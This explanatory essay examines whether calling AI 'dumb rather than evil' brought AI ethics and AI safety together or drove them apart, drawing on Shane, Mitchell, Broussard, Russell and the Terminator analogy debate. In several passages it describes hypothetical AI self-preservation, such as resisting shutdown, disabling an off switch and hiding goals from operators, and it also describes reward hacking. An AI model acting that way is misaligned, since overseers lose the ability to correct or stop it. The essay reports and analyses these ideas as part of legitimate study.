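# Whether Describing AI as Dumb Rather Than Evil United or Divided AI Ethics and AI Safety

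## What does "dumb rather than evil" mean, and who are AI ethics and AI safety?

"Dumb rather than evil" is shorthand for a way of explaining the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) to the public. From about 2015, talks, books and websites presented AI as doing damage because it takes instructions too literally, understands too little, or pursues a goal that leaves out what people care about, rather than because it is malevolent like the robots of science fiction. This message was meant to correct an old fear, which *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and human survival, finds in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

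Two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety, had reason to welcome the message that AI is dumb rather than evil. AI ethics studies bias, unfairness and other harms of systems already in use. AI safety studies how to keep increasingly capable systems under control and prevent a catastrophe. Relations between the two are poor. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who found on joining the safety side in 2022 that they "despise each other". No published study appears to have measured whether the message brought them closer or drove them further apart, so the answer has to come from indirect evidence. It also depends on exactly what the message claimed.

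### The two communities

Häggström describes AI ethics as dealing with problems caused by present-day technology, such as biased decisions and their effect on social justice, deepfakes, loss of privacy, intellectual property disputes, and the energy AI systems consume. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay about the quarrel between the two groups, traces the field to research on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory, and the social study of science and technology. Its main venues are two conferences that began in 2018, one on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and one on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, is one of the field's best-known figures. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Google fired her in 2020 for writing a paper on the costs of large language models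 and their tendency to promote racism. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

AI safety focuses on what happens once AI becomes capable enough to rival humanity for control. Researchers use the term "existential risk" for the risk of the worst outcomes, which are human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the technical work is on alignment, which means getting an AI system to behave according to the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The field has roots in mid-twentieth-century control theory. Many of its members come from the "rationality" community, which grew up around online forums on how to reason well, and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

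AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference entirely its own. Much of its work appears in preprints, blog posts, and forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. To compare safety papers with ethics papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had to collect some of the safety papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They also note that the two communities have different funding sources. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* names Elon Musk as an early donor to AI safety, through the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has a larger presence today, and Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* calls it a major player.

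Many writers assign "near-term" problems to AI ethics and "long-term" problems to AI safety. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object that these labels combine four separate choices. A researcher can study today's systems or much more advanced ones, immediate effects or distant ones, well-understood problems or speculative ones, and harms of every size or only very large ones. For example, research on how unfair decisions by current software might make inequality last for generations concerns present capabilities and long-term impacts, so it fits neither label.

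The split also produces disagreements that are partly imaginary. In an example from Prunkl and Whittlestone, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect it soon. Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. The two men actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now. Stix and Maas suggest in *Bridging the Gap* (2021) that the two groups may also have different ideas of how much uncertainty is acceptable, which has little to do with dates.

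Others dislike what the labels imply. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* points out that "near-term" can make people sound myopic, while "long-term" can sound like self-congratulation. Häggström just thinks "long-term" is out of date. He writes that as late as 2021, estimates of when AI would reach the critical level tended to run to decades, but by 2024 they were often down to single-digit years. "Ethics" and "safety" are not much more precise. Prominent moral philosophers work on the distant future, discrimination by a machine is a safety matter for the person it harms, and "AI safety" used to mean practical things like stopping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*.

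The names "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are still useful if the boundary between them stays loose. Many researchers work in both, and the public debate about AI has more than two sides. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies.

### Three claims that deny malice

People who say that AI is dumb rather than evil may mean different things. One meaning, the incapacity claim, is that AI is dangerous because it is not smart enough for the jobs people give it. UW CSE's *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a University of Washington notice, quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos as saying that the trouble with computers is that "they’re too stupid and they’ve already taken over the world."

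Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make a scholarly version of this claim in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. One of their examples is MIDAS, an algorithm that Michigan used to detect unemployment benefit fraud, which falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One of the people affected, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. An algorithm can do this kind of harm without being clever or having a goal of its own. Raji and colleagues classified such failures using 283 incidents from between 2012 and 2021. The failures range from attempting tasks that no software could perform, such as reading criminality from a face, to bad engineering and inflated marketing. They chose the incidents because the technology had failed, so the collection is a good guide to how AI products fail but a poor one to how often.

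The literalness claim is that AI is dangerous because it does exactly what people told it to do, which is not what they meant. The researcher and humorist Janelle Shane gave a popular talk built on this idea. This can happen because developers can rarely measure what they want, so they train the system on a measurable proxy. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings standing in for helpful conversation and passing a set of automatic tests standing in for working code. Training then strengthens whatever scores well. If a coding model passes the tests without producing a program that works, it has met the stated objective but not the intended one. Researchers call this reward hacking, or specification gaming.

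The third is the indifference claim, which holds that a very capable AI would be dangerous even without malice, because its goals would leave out what people value. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* says the worry is "competence", not malevolence, and gives the standard illustration. People who build a hydroelectric dam drown any ants in the valley without hating them.

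Häggström sets out two ideas that extend the anthill argument to machines. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a smarter machine isn't necessarily kinder. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate steps help with nearly every final goal. A machine is more likely to succeed if it stays switched on, acquires resources and, while people can still stop it, hides any goal they would object to. An AI could therefore deceive its operators and resist shutdown without bearing them any ill will. Häggström grants that none of this is proven like a mathematical theorem, but he thinks the framework has held up well under more than a decade of criticism.

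The three claims therefore agree on motive, and the evidence so far mostly supports them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that studies have not demonstrated persistent malign objectives in the most capable deployed models, although models in experiments have exploited loopholes and taken harmful actions.

The claims differ on how capable AI is. The incapacity claim suggests that AI is too weak to take over anything, except in the sense that people have given it work it cannot do. The indifference claim attributes the danger to the machine's strength. The literalness claim is compatible with either view. In *Friendly AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, put weak and strong machines on a single scale. He wrote that as long as machines are "relatively dumb", human goals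 will prevail and the only question is how much trouble the machines cause before people solve the alignment problem. He argued that the reverse is true with a superintelligence. A badly stated goal is the same mistake at both ends of his scale, but the machine's strength affects whether anyone can correct it.

Raji and colleagues reject that continuity. They argue that fearing a badly specified objective means assuming the industry can get AI to carry out any objective it states clearly, when many of the products in their incidents failed at their basic task. On this reading, even the claim that AI follows its instructions literally overstates what it can do. The objection is strong for the fraud detectors and tenant-screening tools they describe, but much weaker for the far more capable systems that companies have released since 2021, when their incidents end.

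A person can hold both the incapacity and indifference claims. The same university notice that quotes Domingos also mentions computers misinterpreting directions, and adds that AI with general intelligence, though a long way off, would require safeguards. The two claims conflict when someone uses the weakness of present systems to dismiss the danger of future systems, or treats warnings about future systems as advertising for present ones. Gebru makes the second kind of argument in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She contrasts the "faulty, unreliable systems" that companies sell with their talk of superintelligence, and considers claims of existential risk overblown.

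One hypothesis is that the framing united people who heard it as saying that AI is not malicious, which they agreed on, and divided people who heard opposite claims about AI's capability. There is some reason to take the second part seriously. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* describes the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as arguably the main difference between the communities, and traces their disputes over urgency, money, regulation and each other's good faith to that difference. However, this is a judgement about what they disagree on, and the essay does not consider whether popular talks or books contributed to the disagreement.

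### What would count as united or divided

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh score research papers on two scales. Engagement is how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions, and integration is how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. Papers high on both are "critical bridging", which builds something together while being open about the remaining disagreements. High engagement with low integration is "radical confrontation", which aims to discredit the other side. High integration with low engagement is "compartmentalized coexistence", where the two sets of concerns appear side by side and nobody asks the difficult questions. Papers low on both count as disengaged.

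By that standard, evidence that the communities are united would include joint papers, shared institutions, policy demands signed by both sides, and citations that discuss the other field's arguments. A passing citation is weak evidence. Evidence of division would include rival demands on lawmakers, open hostility, and calls for the other side to keep quiet. Many such calls rest on the distraction argument, the claim that focusing on existential risk diverts attention, money and lawmaking from present harms.

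Häggström began his essay expecting both sides to be equally at fault, but concluded that calls to back away come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He also says that his sympathies are with the safety side, and *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* records grievances on both sides. Ethics researchers complain that safety people belittle their work and dismiss their expertise, while safety researchers complain that they are met with ridicule instead of arguments. One example of this ridicule is calling large language models "spicy autocorrect", an insult that expresses the claim that AI is incapable.

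Most researchers may be neither actively united nor actively divided. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4 percent of the 3,555 papers in their collection as disengaged. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but an ordinary paper on facial recognition, for example, could also score low because it had no reason to mention loss of control. Not mentioning the other field's concerns is evidence against unity, but not much evidence of a quarrel.

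Relations between the two communities are easier to describe than to explain, because the communities have reasons to clash besides the framing. They come from different disciplines and have different manners. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reports anecdotes of safety researchers at ethics conferences whose blunt questions came across as interrogation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave private funding, lobbying and the sociology of the two groups out of their study, though they say these may be the primary drivers of radical confrontation. The timing is also weak evidence of cause. Prunkl and Whittlestone described hostility in 2020, before ChatGPT and before the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Both events changed the argument for reasons unrelated to the framing.

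The division could also influence which framing researchers choose, rather than result from it. A researcher who already doubts that AI will ever be powerful has good reason to prefer the claim that AI is incapable. Determining the direction of influence would require a record of researchers' attitudes before and after they encountered the framing, or an experiment that randomly exposed them to different claims. Without either, the most direct evidence comes from people who use the framing themselves when they propose to work with the other community or attack it.

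## What did popular talks and books say about how AI goes wrong?

The talks and books that brought the framing to the public all reject the film image of a robot that turns on its makers. They disagree about what the real danger is, and some authors give more than one answer.

### Janelle Shane's two answers

Shane is an optics researcher who has blogged about the strange output of neural networks since 2016. In Amara's transcript of her ten-minute 2019 TED talk, *The danger of AI is weirder than you think*, she opens by describing how she and some middle-school coders gave an algorithm more than 1,600 existing ice cream flavors and got back "Pumpkin Trash Break" and "Strawberry Cream Disease". She asks whether the AI is trying to kill us or trying to do what we asked. She says AI in films goes wrong because it decides to stop obeying, but the AI we have is "not nearly smart enough for that".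 She puts its computing power at about that of an earthworm, or a honeybee at most.

Shane's main example is a pile of robot parts that has to get from point A to point B. A conventional programmer would write out every step for assembling the parts into a robot with legs and then for walking. With machine learning, the programmer supplies only the goal, and the program finds a way to reach it by trial and error. In her example, it stacks the parts into a tower, which falls over and lands on point B. She concludes that the danger of AI is that "it's going to do exactly what we ask it to do", not that it will rebel.

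Other programs in the talk found similar loopholes. Some that were supposed to move fast did so by somersaulting or twitching along the floor, since nobody had told them to run facing forward. Some that learned in simulations gained energy by exploiting errors in the simulator's math. When David Ha had an AI design a robot's legs for an obstacle course, he had to strictly limit their size, because otherwise the robot could reach the end without what most people would call walking.

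Shane then turns to failures that come from data. Researchers who trained a program to recognize a fish called a tench found that it was identifying the fish by human fingers. The tench is a trophy fish, so many of the training photographs showed someone holding one. In another of her examples, Amazon built an AI to sort résumés and trained it on the résumés of people it had hired before. The AI learned to avoid applicants who had gone to women's colleges or whose résumés contained the word "women", and Amazon abandoned it. As with the tower, Shane says the AI technically did what it was asked to do, and that Amazon had "accidentally asked it to do the wrong thing". She also discusses the algorithms that recommend content on Facebook and YouTube, which are designed to increase clicks and views and do so partly by recommending conspiracy theories and bigotry.

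The talk therefore presents discrimination against women and a robot that falls over as two results of one problem. That explanation doesn't fit all of her examples equally well. She describes a fatal accident in 2016, when a driver used Tesla's Autopilot on city streets and the car failed to brake for a truck crossing in front of it. She thinks the system had learned to recognize trucks from behind, as they appear on a highway, and probably mistook the side of this one for a road sign. The crash is a better example of the incapacity claim than of the literalness claim, because the system failed at a task that its designers had specified reasonably well.

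In her book of the same year, *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, Shane says outright that AI's weakness is itself the danger, whereas in the talk she mostly used it to explain why AI won't rebel. An extract in Outlook Business lists five "principles of AI weirdness". The first is that AI is dangerous because it is "not smart enough", rather than because it is too smart. The second and third are that AI has roughly the brainpower of a worm and doesn't really understand the problem people want it to solve. The fourth repeats her line from the talk that AI will do exactly what you tell it to, which she qualifies with "or at least it will try its best". The fifth is that AI takes the path of least resistance.

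These two claims fit together for the programs Shane was describing, because a program that doesn't understand the purpose of a task has only the stated goal to work from. But they lead to opposite predictions about what happens as AI improves. If AI goes wrong because it isn't smart enough, a smarter system should be safer, but if it goes wrong because it pursues a badly stated goal, a smarter system may be better at finding unwanted ways to meet that goal. In 2019 a popular author had little reason to choose between the two claims, because the systems she could experiment with were both weak and literal.

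The book extract has much in common with AI ethics. Shane writes that algorithms for parole, loans and résumé screening can be as prejudiced as the people they replace, and sometimes more so. She warns that companies advertise AI as impartial when its behavior is measurably biased, and that people behind the scenes often do the work that a company credits to its AI. Her views have much less in common with AI safety. When the host of Science Friday's *For Better Or Weirder* (2019) asked her whether to fear machines that outsmart us and take over, she sided with the researchers who don't expect such AI in our lifetimes, and added "Probably not even close". She reasoned that brains, and ordinary tasks like laundry, are more complicated than people think. She left open that it might happen someday, so her objection was about timing, which has since become much harder to be confident about.

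In Scientific American's *Please Don't Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, an interview from a special edition dated March 2025, Shane said that generative AI still made the same kinds of mistakes it had made from the beginning. Her example was a giraffe born without spots at a Tennessee zoo in 2023. Image-labeling algorithms labeled it as spotted because their training data contained hardly any pictures of giraffes without spots. She thought that bias also remained, because extra training had removed "a lot of the surface nastiness" without changing the underlying data.

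The mistakes had become more convincing. Shane had not predicted that people would sell AI-generated books of mushroom-hunting advice, some of it dangerous. She attributed this to chatbots being trained to sound correct, when people want them to give correct information. This is the literalness claim again, and unlike the comparison with a worm, it doesn't require the model to be weak. Her advice to avoid generative AI wherever a correct answer matters depends on how often models are wrong, and it has become harder to defend as they have improved.

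### "Too stupid": Domingos, Mitchell and Broussard

Domingos had made the claim about AI's incapacity in a more quotable form four years before Shane. He said that computers are too stupid and have already taken over the world, whereas people usually worry that they will get too smart and take it over. In April 2015 UW CSE presented the remark as a comment on the state of AI "at this stage", alongside the view that fears of a machine takeover were greatly exaggerated. The remark also appears in his 2015 book, *The Master Algorithm*.

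Domingos's joke depends on computers being both stupid and in charge, since a stupid computer with no authority is harmless. His point is that people have given authority to computers that can't use it well. He doesn't say who gets hurt, or whether smarter machines would help or create new problems. This makes the line easy to reuse, and others later used it against AI safety.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned against misplaced trust in AI in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (Mitchell, 2019), an essay published in the *New York Times* in November 2018 and reprinted in a journal the next year. She argued that AI systems don't understand what they process in any humanlike way. Her phone transcribed "bareheaded man" as "bear headed man", and Google Translate translated the "pen" in a sentence about a pig as a writing pen. In one experiment, researchers pasted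 a small elephant into the corner of a living-room picture, and vision programs began to misidentify other objects in the room. Programs that played a video game at a superhuman level failed when the background color changed.

Such errors are often funny, but Mitchell also imagined an airport system that mistakes a passenger's face for a criminal's, and a self-driving car that misses a pedestrian in unusual light. Attackers can also cause errors on purpose, for example by putting inconspicuous stickers on a stop sign so that a car's vision system reads it as a yield sign. Mitchell thought the greatest danger of AI was that people would trust it too much and give it too much autonomy without knowing its limits. She quoted Domingos in support, and used the same line in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, as Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence Quotes* records.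 The book also has an example similar to the tench. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature* retells how a graduate student thought he had trained a network to detect animals in photographs, when it was detecting blurry backgrounds.

The claim that AI goes wrong because it is incapable isn't inherently an AI ethics claim. Mitchell's 2018 essay makes it while saying almost nothing about race, gender or inequality. A reader could accept the whole essay and come away worried about robustness and security, which many AI safety researchers also study.

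Meredith Broussard, a data journalist at New York University and former software developer, tied the idea that AI is dumb most firmly to social injustice in *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018). She distinguishes general AI, the thinking machine of films, from narrow AI, a mathematical tool for prediction. TLF Research's *Book Review* quotes her calling this "the difference between dreams and reality". She criticizes "technochauvinism", the belief that a technological solution is always best. Aggarwal (2019), in *Book Review*, summarizes her argument that computation suits well-defined problems, such as parallel parking, but scales badly to open-ended ones, such as driving. She argues that computers are dangerous tools for judgments like who should get parole because they can't grasp meaning, and that a low-tech solution, such as giving schools more textbooks, is sometimes better.

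Broussard blames the people who build AI more than Shane does. In Shane's talk, well-meaning people accidentally give a machine the wrong problem, and the remedy is learning to communicate with it. Broussard thinks the makers often should have known better. In the Los Angeles Times' *Talking with Meredith Broussard about ‘Artificial Unintelligence’* (2018), she rejects Mark Zuckerberg's statement that he had never imagined election interference when he started Facebook. She had the same education and had thought of it, and she says that the people who built these systems "fundamentally don't really care". She also credits the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney with showing that searches for Black-sounding names brought up ads for things like bail bonds. Broussard says Sweeney noticed this because her own name is Latanya.

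People can take "the machine isn't evil" to mean "nobody is to blame". Broussard's version rules out that reading, which matters for how well the framing could serve as common ground. Aggarwal admired the book but thought it sometimes blamed Silicon Valley culture for too many of society's problems.

By 2023 Broussard was applying the distinction between real and imaginary AI to the debate over extinction. Vo (2023), in *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer*, interviewed her about an experiment in running her own mammograms through an open-source AI. It found the cancer, but she got a circle around one area and a score between zero and one instead of the humanlike diagnosis she had half expected. She took this as typical of the gap between what people imagine and what they get, and said people tend to confuse real AI with "Hollywood AI" such as the Terminator. When Vo asked about the one-sentence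 letter in which some 350 technology leaders warned of human extinction, Broussard turned to harms people were already suffering. She cited a Rotterdam welfare-fraud algorithm that, in her account, simply picked out recent immigrants, and soap dispensers that don't detect darker skin.

### Stuart Russell and King Midas

Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, tells much the same story as Shane about literal obedience, but with a far more capable machine. In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), which has about 1.5 million views on one transcript site, Russell compares a badly specified AI to King Midas's wish. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got exactly that, and starved. Russell calls this the value alignment problem and traces the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that we had better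 be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one "which we really desire".

Russell adds a step that Shane's examples don't have. A capable robot told to fetch coffee can work out that it would fail if somebody switched it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch and deal with anyone who might interfere. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This step turns the literalness claim into the indifference claim. Russell's robot might stop people from rewriting its goal, which Shane's tower doesn't do after it falls.

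Stuart Russell's proposed solution is to stop giving machines fixed goals. A robot's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, but it should be uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them by watching what people choose. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell at TED 2017* (2017) describes the result as "robots with uncertainty". Russell says he and his colleagues can prove that such a robot benefits its user, and that its incentive to allow a shutdown depends on how uncertain it is.

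A robot that is unsure whether its plan would help its owner can do better by letting her switch it off. Suppose it thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to her. If it acts without asking, the expected value is +1. If it lets her decide, and she knows which case it is, she allows the good plan and switches the robot off before the bad one, so the expected value is half of 10, or +5. If the robot were certain that the plan was worth +10, deferring to her would gain it nothing. The argument relies on the owner judging correctly, and Russell accepted that she might not. When the host asked whether a robot should obey every attempt to switch it off, he called this a terrible idea and began to describe a self-driving car with a five-year-old inside.

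Most of the other failures in Russell's talk are comic. A digital assistant delays the secretary-general's plane so that its user can make his anniversary dinner. A household robot finds the fridge empty and cooks the cat because it doesn't understand that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. The Future of Life Institute puts the cat example in a sequence with a much simpler machine, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which will smear a kitten's mess across the living room because it is only following a procedure. Jokes like these would fit in Shane's talk, but Russell's purpose is different, since he had introduced the problem by asking why better AI might be a catastrophe.

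Russell expanded the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). An article drawn from the book, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, describes the "standard model" of AI as a machine that pursues a fixed objective supplied by people. People can't state their objectives completely and correctly, so he thinks success under this model could be catastrophic. His present-day example is a social media algorithm that learns to maximize clicks by manipulating what people prefer, with disastrous effects on democracy.

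Shane and Russell both describe recommendation algorithms accurately, but they disagree about what the algorithms are evidence of. Shane says they spread bigotry because they have no concept of what bigotry is, which she takes to show how little AI understands. Russell treats them as an early, weak example of a problem that would be far worse if AI had superhuman ability and acted on a global scale.

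Russell's account hardly mentions race or inequality. The one exception came when he answered questions after the talk and said a robot that learned human values from books would have to allow for bias in the evidence, because books are mostly about kings, princes and "elite white male people doing stuff". This is close to a standard concern in AI ethics about training data, but he raised it as a technical difficulty for the learner and didn't discuss whom a biased system would harm.

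*Human Compatible* mattered to AI safety partly because Russell lent his standing to a subject that many people associated with films. *Book Review* (2020), on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with the rationality community, treated the book's existence as proof that "top scientists now think AI safety is worth writing books about".

### Mitchell's reply to Russell

Mitchell (2019), *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, was the most direct popular criticism of Russell. It discussed his example of a superintelligent climate control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by getting rid of people. Mitchell found it implausible that a machine could be better than any human at "general wisdom and social skills", as Bostrom defines superintelligence, yet lack the common sense to see that nobody wanted this. She argued that human intelligence is bound up with emotions,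 values and a sense of self. In her view, a generally intelligent machine would develop its goals along with its other qualities by living in human society, rather than simply having them inserted. She thought such machines were many decades away, if not centuries.

In his article, Russell answers a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held that a program clever enough to subvert society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell replied that the program might understand them perfectly well, but if its objective leaves out something people care about, damage to that thing doesn't count as a problem under the objective.

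This succeeds against Brooks but is less decisive against Mitchell. Russell's reasoning starts from a machine with a fixed objective, and Mitchell doubts that general intelligence could work that way, though she admits she can't prove it. She suggests instead that machines would acquire their values by growing up among people, but they might then acquire bad ones. People grow up in human society too, and Russell remarks in his talk that "some of us are downright nasty".

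Mitchell's December 2022 column in Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, describes how the same anecdotes could divide their audience. It begins with amusing failures. One programmer wanted his Roomba to stop bumping into furniture, so he connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalized hits on the front bumper, and it learned to drive backward. Alignment researchers, she wrote, see "a darker side to these anecdotes" and believe that machines' failure to discern what people want is an existential risk. She reported little overlap between these researchers and the people worried about bias, privacy and job loss, and called the situation "something of an AI culture war". This is one informed observer's impression, and she doesn't say that the anecdotes caused the quarrel, but it does show that sharing these stories had not brought the two groups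 to agreement by 2022.

### AI safety also disowned the evil robot

AI safety advocates were rejecting the idea that AI would be malicious before most of these talks and books appeared. In the World Economic Forum article *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (December 2014), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that advanced AI probably wouldn't "wake up" or be malicious, and that imagining otherwise meant thinking of it as too much like a person. He worried that it might wipe out humanity as a side effect of using all available resources for its goals, such as making paperclips or winning an election. He quoted his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that "The AI does not love you, nor does it hate you", but that you are made of atoms it could use for something else.

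The Future of Life Institute's page on AI myths says the real worry "isn't malevolence, but competence". It identifies three mistakes in the film scenario, about consciousness, evil and robots. Whether a machine is conscious makes no difference to the person it harms, such as someone hit by a driverless car. A machine can also have a goal without having feelings, in the sense that a heat-seeking missile has a goal. And a superhuman AI wouldn't need a robot body, because with an internet connection it could outsmart financial markets or pay people to do its work.

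The institute's worry about competence contradicts Shane's first principle, because the myths page suggests that more intelligence would make AI more dangerous, while Shane's book suggests that it would make AI safer.

Much of the irritation on the safety side was with journalists. The institute complains on its page about articles illustrated with armed robots and "red shiny eyes". In a 2018 conversation with the writer Sam Harris, Yudkowsky said people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put the Terminator on every article about the subject. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, retells Russell's story of guessing at a World Economic Forum meeting, strictly off the record, that superintelligent AI might arrive within his children's lifetime. A newspaper article appeared less than two hours later. In October 2019 Russell opened a piece in the *New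 York Times*, which The Lowdown Blog (2019) reproduces in part, by setting aside the Hollywood robot that "becomes conscious and decides to hate humans". That month the magazine article from his book ran with a picture of a robot hand holding a human skull.

The institute's page also suggests that news coverage makes the debate look worse than it is, because people who know each other's positions only from media quotes will probably think they disagree more than they do. Its examples are researchers who doubt that superintelligence is near and researchers who worry about it. The same could well be true of AI ethics and AI safety, although the page doesn't mention them.

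### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

Not everyone on the safety side wanted to drop the comparison to *Terminator*. In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022) attacked the usual disclaimer that AI risk is not like the film. skluug was responding to a March 2021 podcast in which the writer Matt Yglesias asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the threat in *Terminator 2* was real. Piper answered that AI risk doesn't look much like *Terminator* and made fun of the idea of robots that develop a deep loathing for humanity.

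But in the first film, Skynet, the military AI, decides to exterminate humanity because it "saw all people as a threat", not because it hates them. In the second, it fights back when its operators panic and try to shut it down. As skluug points out, this is instrumental convergence, the idea that safety advocates say the films leave out. Russell had made a similar comparison in his TED talk, saying that the trouble with the coffee robot is "exactly the plot" of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL pursues a mission that conflicts with what the crew want.

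The blogger is right about what is in the films, but they don't match the safety literature perfectly, because that literature describes two kinds of indifference. Yudkowsky's line about atoms and the institute's ants describe a machine that kills people because they are in the way, while Skynet kills them because they might stop it, which is closer to Russell's robot and its off switch.

skluug's broader charge is that the disclaimer misleads the public. The basic concern is that AI may become more powerful than people and may not share their goals, and *The Terminator* conveys both. skluug argues that an advocate who denies the resemblance and then describes machines exterminating humanity will confuse listeners or make them suspect evasion. skluug calls it "fundamentally dishonest" to choose a message for its effect on the audience without regard to whether it is true, and suggests that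 advocates really disown the film because they don't want to sound crazy.

The post concedes that the time travel in *Terminator* is absurd and that its war between people and machines is far too even for a contest with a superintelligence. Some researchers also expect a different kind of AI disaster. The journalist Dylan Matthews had cited the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to argue that a real catastrophe would be "creepier" than the film. But Matthews took Christiano's warning about influence-seeking AI systems to mean persuasion, and Christiano replied that control of the military was a central example of what he meant. A commenter under the post, evidently Matthews, accepted the correction and said he had not seen *Terminator* in a while.

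Yglesias defended comparing AI to the Terminator films in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He granted that most people remember the films for Arnold Schwarzenegger's fights, and that the relevant part, Skynet's decision to start a nuclear war, happens offscreen. He proposed using the film as an entry point and explaining which part he meant. Having to explain the reference loses some of the advantage of using a famous film, and an official or engineer who hears "Terminator" may stop listening before the explanation. It isn't dishonest to emphasize to such an audience how AI risk differs from the film, as long as the differences are real, but it is false to say that Skynet acts from hatred.

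Nobody in this exchange had evidence of how audiences respond, and Yglesias wasn't sure that public awareness mattered much. But he noticed that researchers who see no danger from superintelligence complain about the films too. He quotes a BBC article in which a Facebook research scientist says that an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI is "not going to happen". A listener who hears only "It's not like *Terminator*" therefore can't tell whether the speaker means that the danger is real but has a different cause, or that there is no such danger.

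Yglesias also liked the analogy because it "clearly distinguishes the concern from other AI ethics issues like algorithmic bias". He wanted the public to see catastrophe as a separate subject, whereas Shane's talk had given one explanation for all the harms it covered. The table below sorts the main texts by their claims and shows whether each mentions bias, existential catastrophe or both. Only Mitchell's 2022 column discusses both in any depth, and it does so to describe a dispute.

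| Text | Year | Claim made | Bias, catastrophe or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser's article for the World Economic Forum | 2014 | Indifference | Catastrophe |
| Domingos's remark, as reported by UW CSE | 2015 | Incapacity | Neither |
| Myths page of the Future of Life Institute | Undated | Indifference | Catastrophe |
| TED talk by Russell | 2017 | Literalness and indifference | Catastrophe, with a passing remark on biased books |
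| Broussard's *Artificial Unintelligence*, as reviewed by Aggarwal | 2018 | Incapacity | Bias |
| *New York Times* essay by Mitchell | 2018 | Incapacity | Neither |
| Shane's TED talk, transcript from Amara | 2019 | Literalness, with some incapacity | Bias |
| Shane's book, extract in Outlook Business | 2019 | Incapacity and literalness | Bias |
| Article from *Human Compatible* by Russell | 2019 | Literalness and indifference | Catastrophe |
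| Mitchell's column in Quanta Magazine | 2022 | Literalness, with doubts about indifference | Both |

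## Is a biased algorithm the same kind of failure as a robot that takes its orders literally?

Shane traced the failures of Amazon's résumé sorter and her tower of robot parts to people asking for the wrong thing. The writer Brian Christian goes further and treats AI ethics and AI safety as a single project. Combining them depends on the technical claim that a biased algorithm and an over-literal robot fail for the same reason. This is true for one important kind of bias, and researchers in both fields have proposed similar fixes for it. Other biases have different causes, and better instructions don't remove them.

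### The proxy argument

Suppose people want some outcome V, such as extra care for the sickest patients, and give a system a measurable proxy P. The system optimizes P, either by predicting it as accurately as possible or by acting to raise it. Using P in place of V causes harm only when the two diverge, and it does so even if the system scores very well on P.

Take a clinic that wants to offer extra care to the patients with the greatest need. Its records contain bills but no measure of need, so it ranks patients by predicted spending and admits everyone whose predicted spending is at least 800. Patients in group A cost 100 for each unit of need. Patients in group B have more trouble getting to a doctor, so they cost only 70 for each unit. The need at which a patient gets in is the cut-off divided by the cost per unit:

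- Group A: 800 ÷ 100 = 8
- Group B: 800 ÷ 70 ≈ 11.4

A patient from B has to be about 43 percent sicker than a patient from A to get the same help. The clinic predicts spending of 700 for a patient from B whose need is 10 and turns her away, but it admits a patient from A whose need is 8.

Better forecasting wouldn't help her, because the forecasts in this example are already perfect. Hiding each patient's group from the system might not help either, since a history of low bills leads to the same low forecast. The clinic has to change P, for example by predicting how many illnesses a patient will have.

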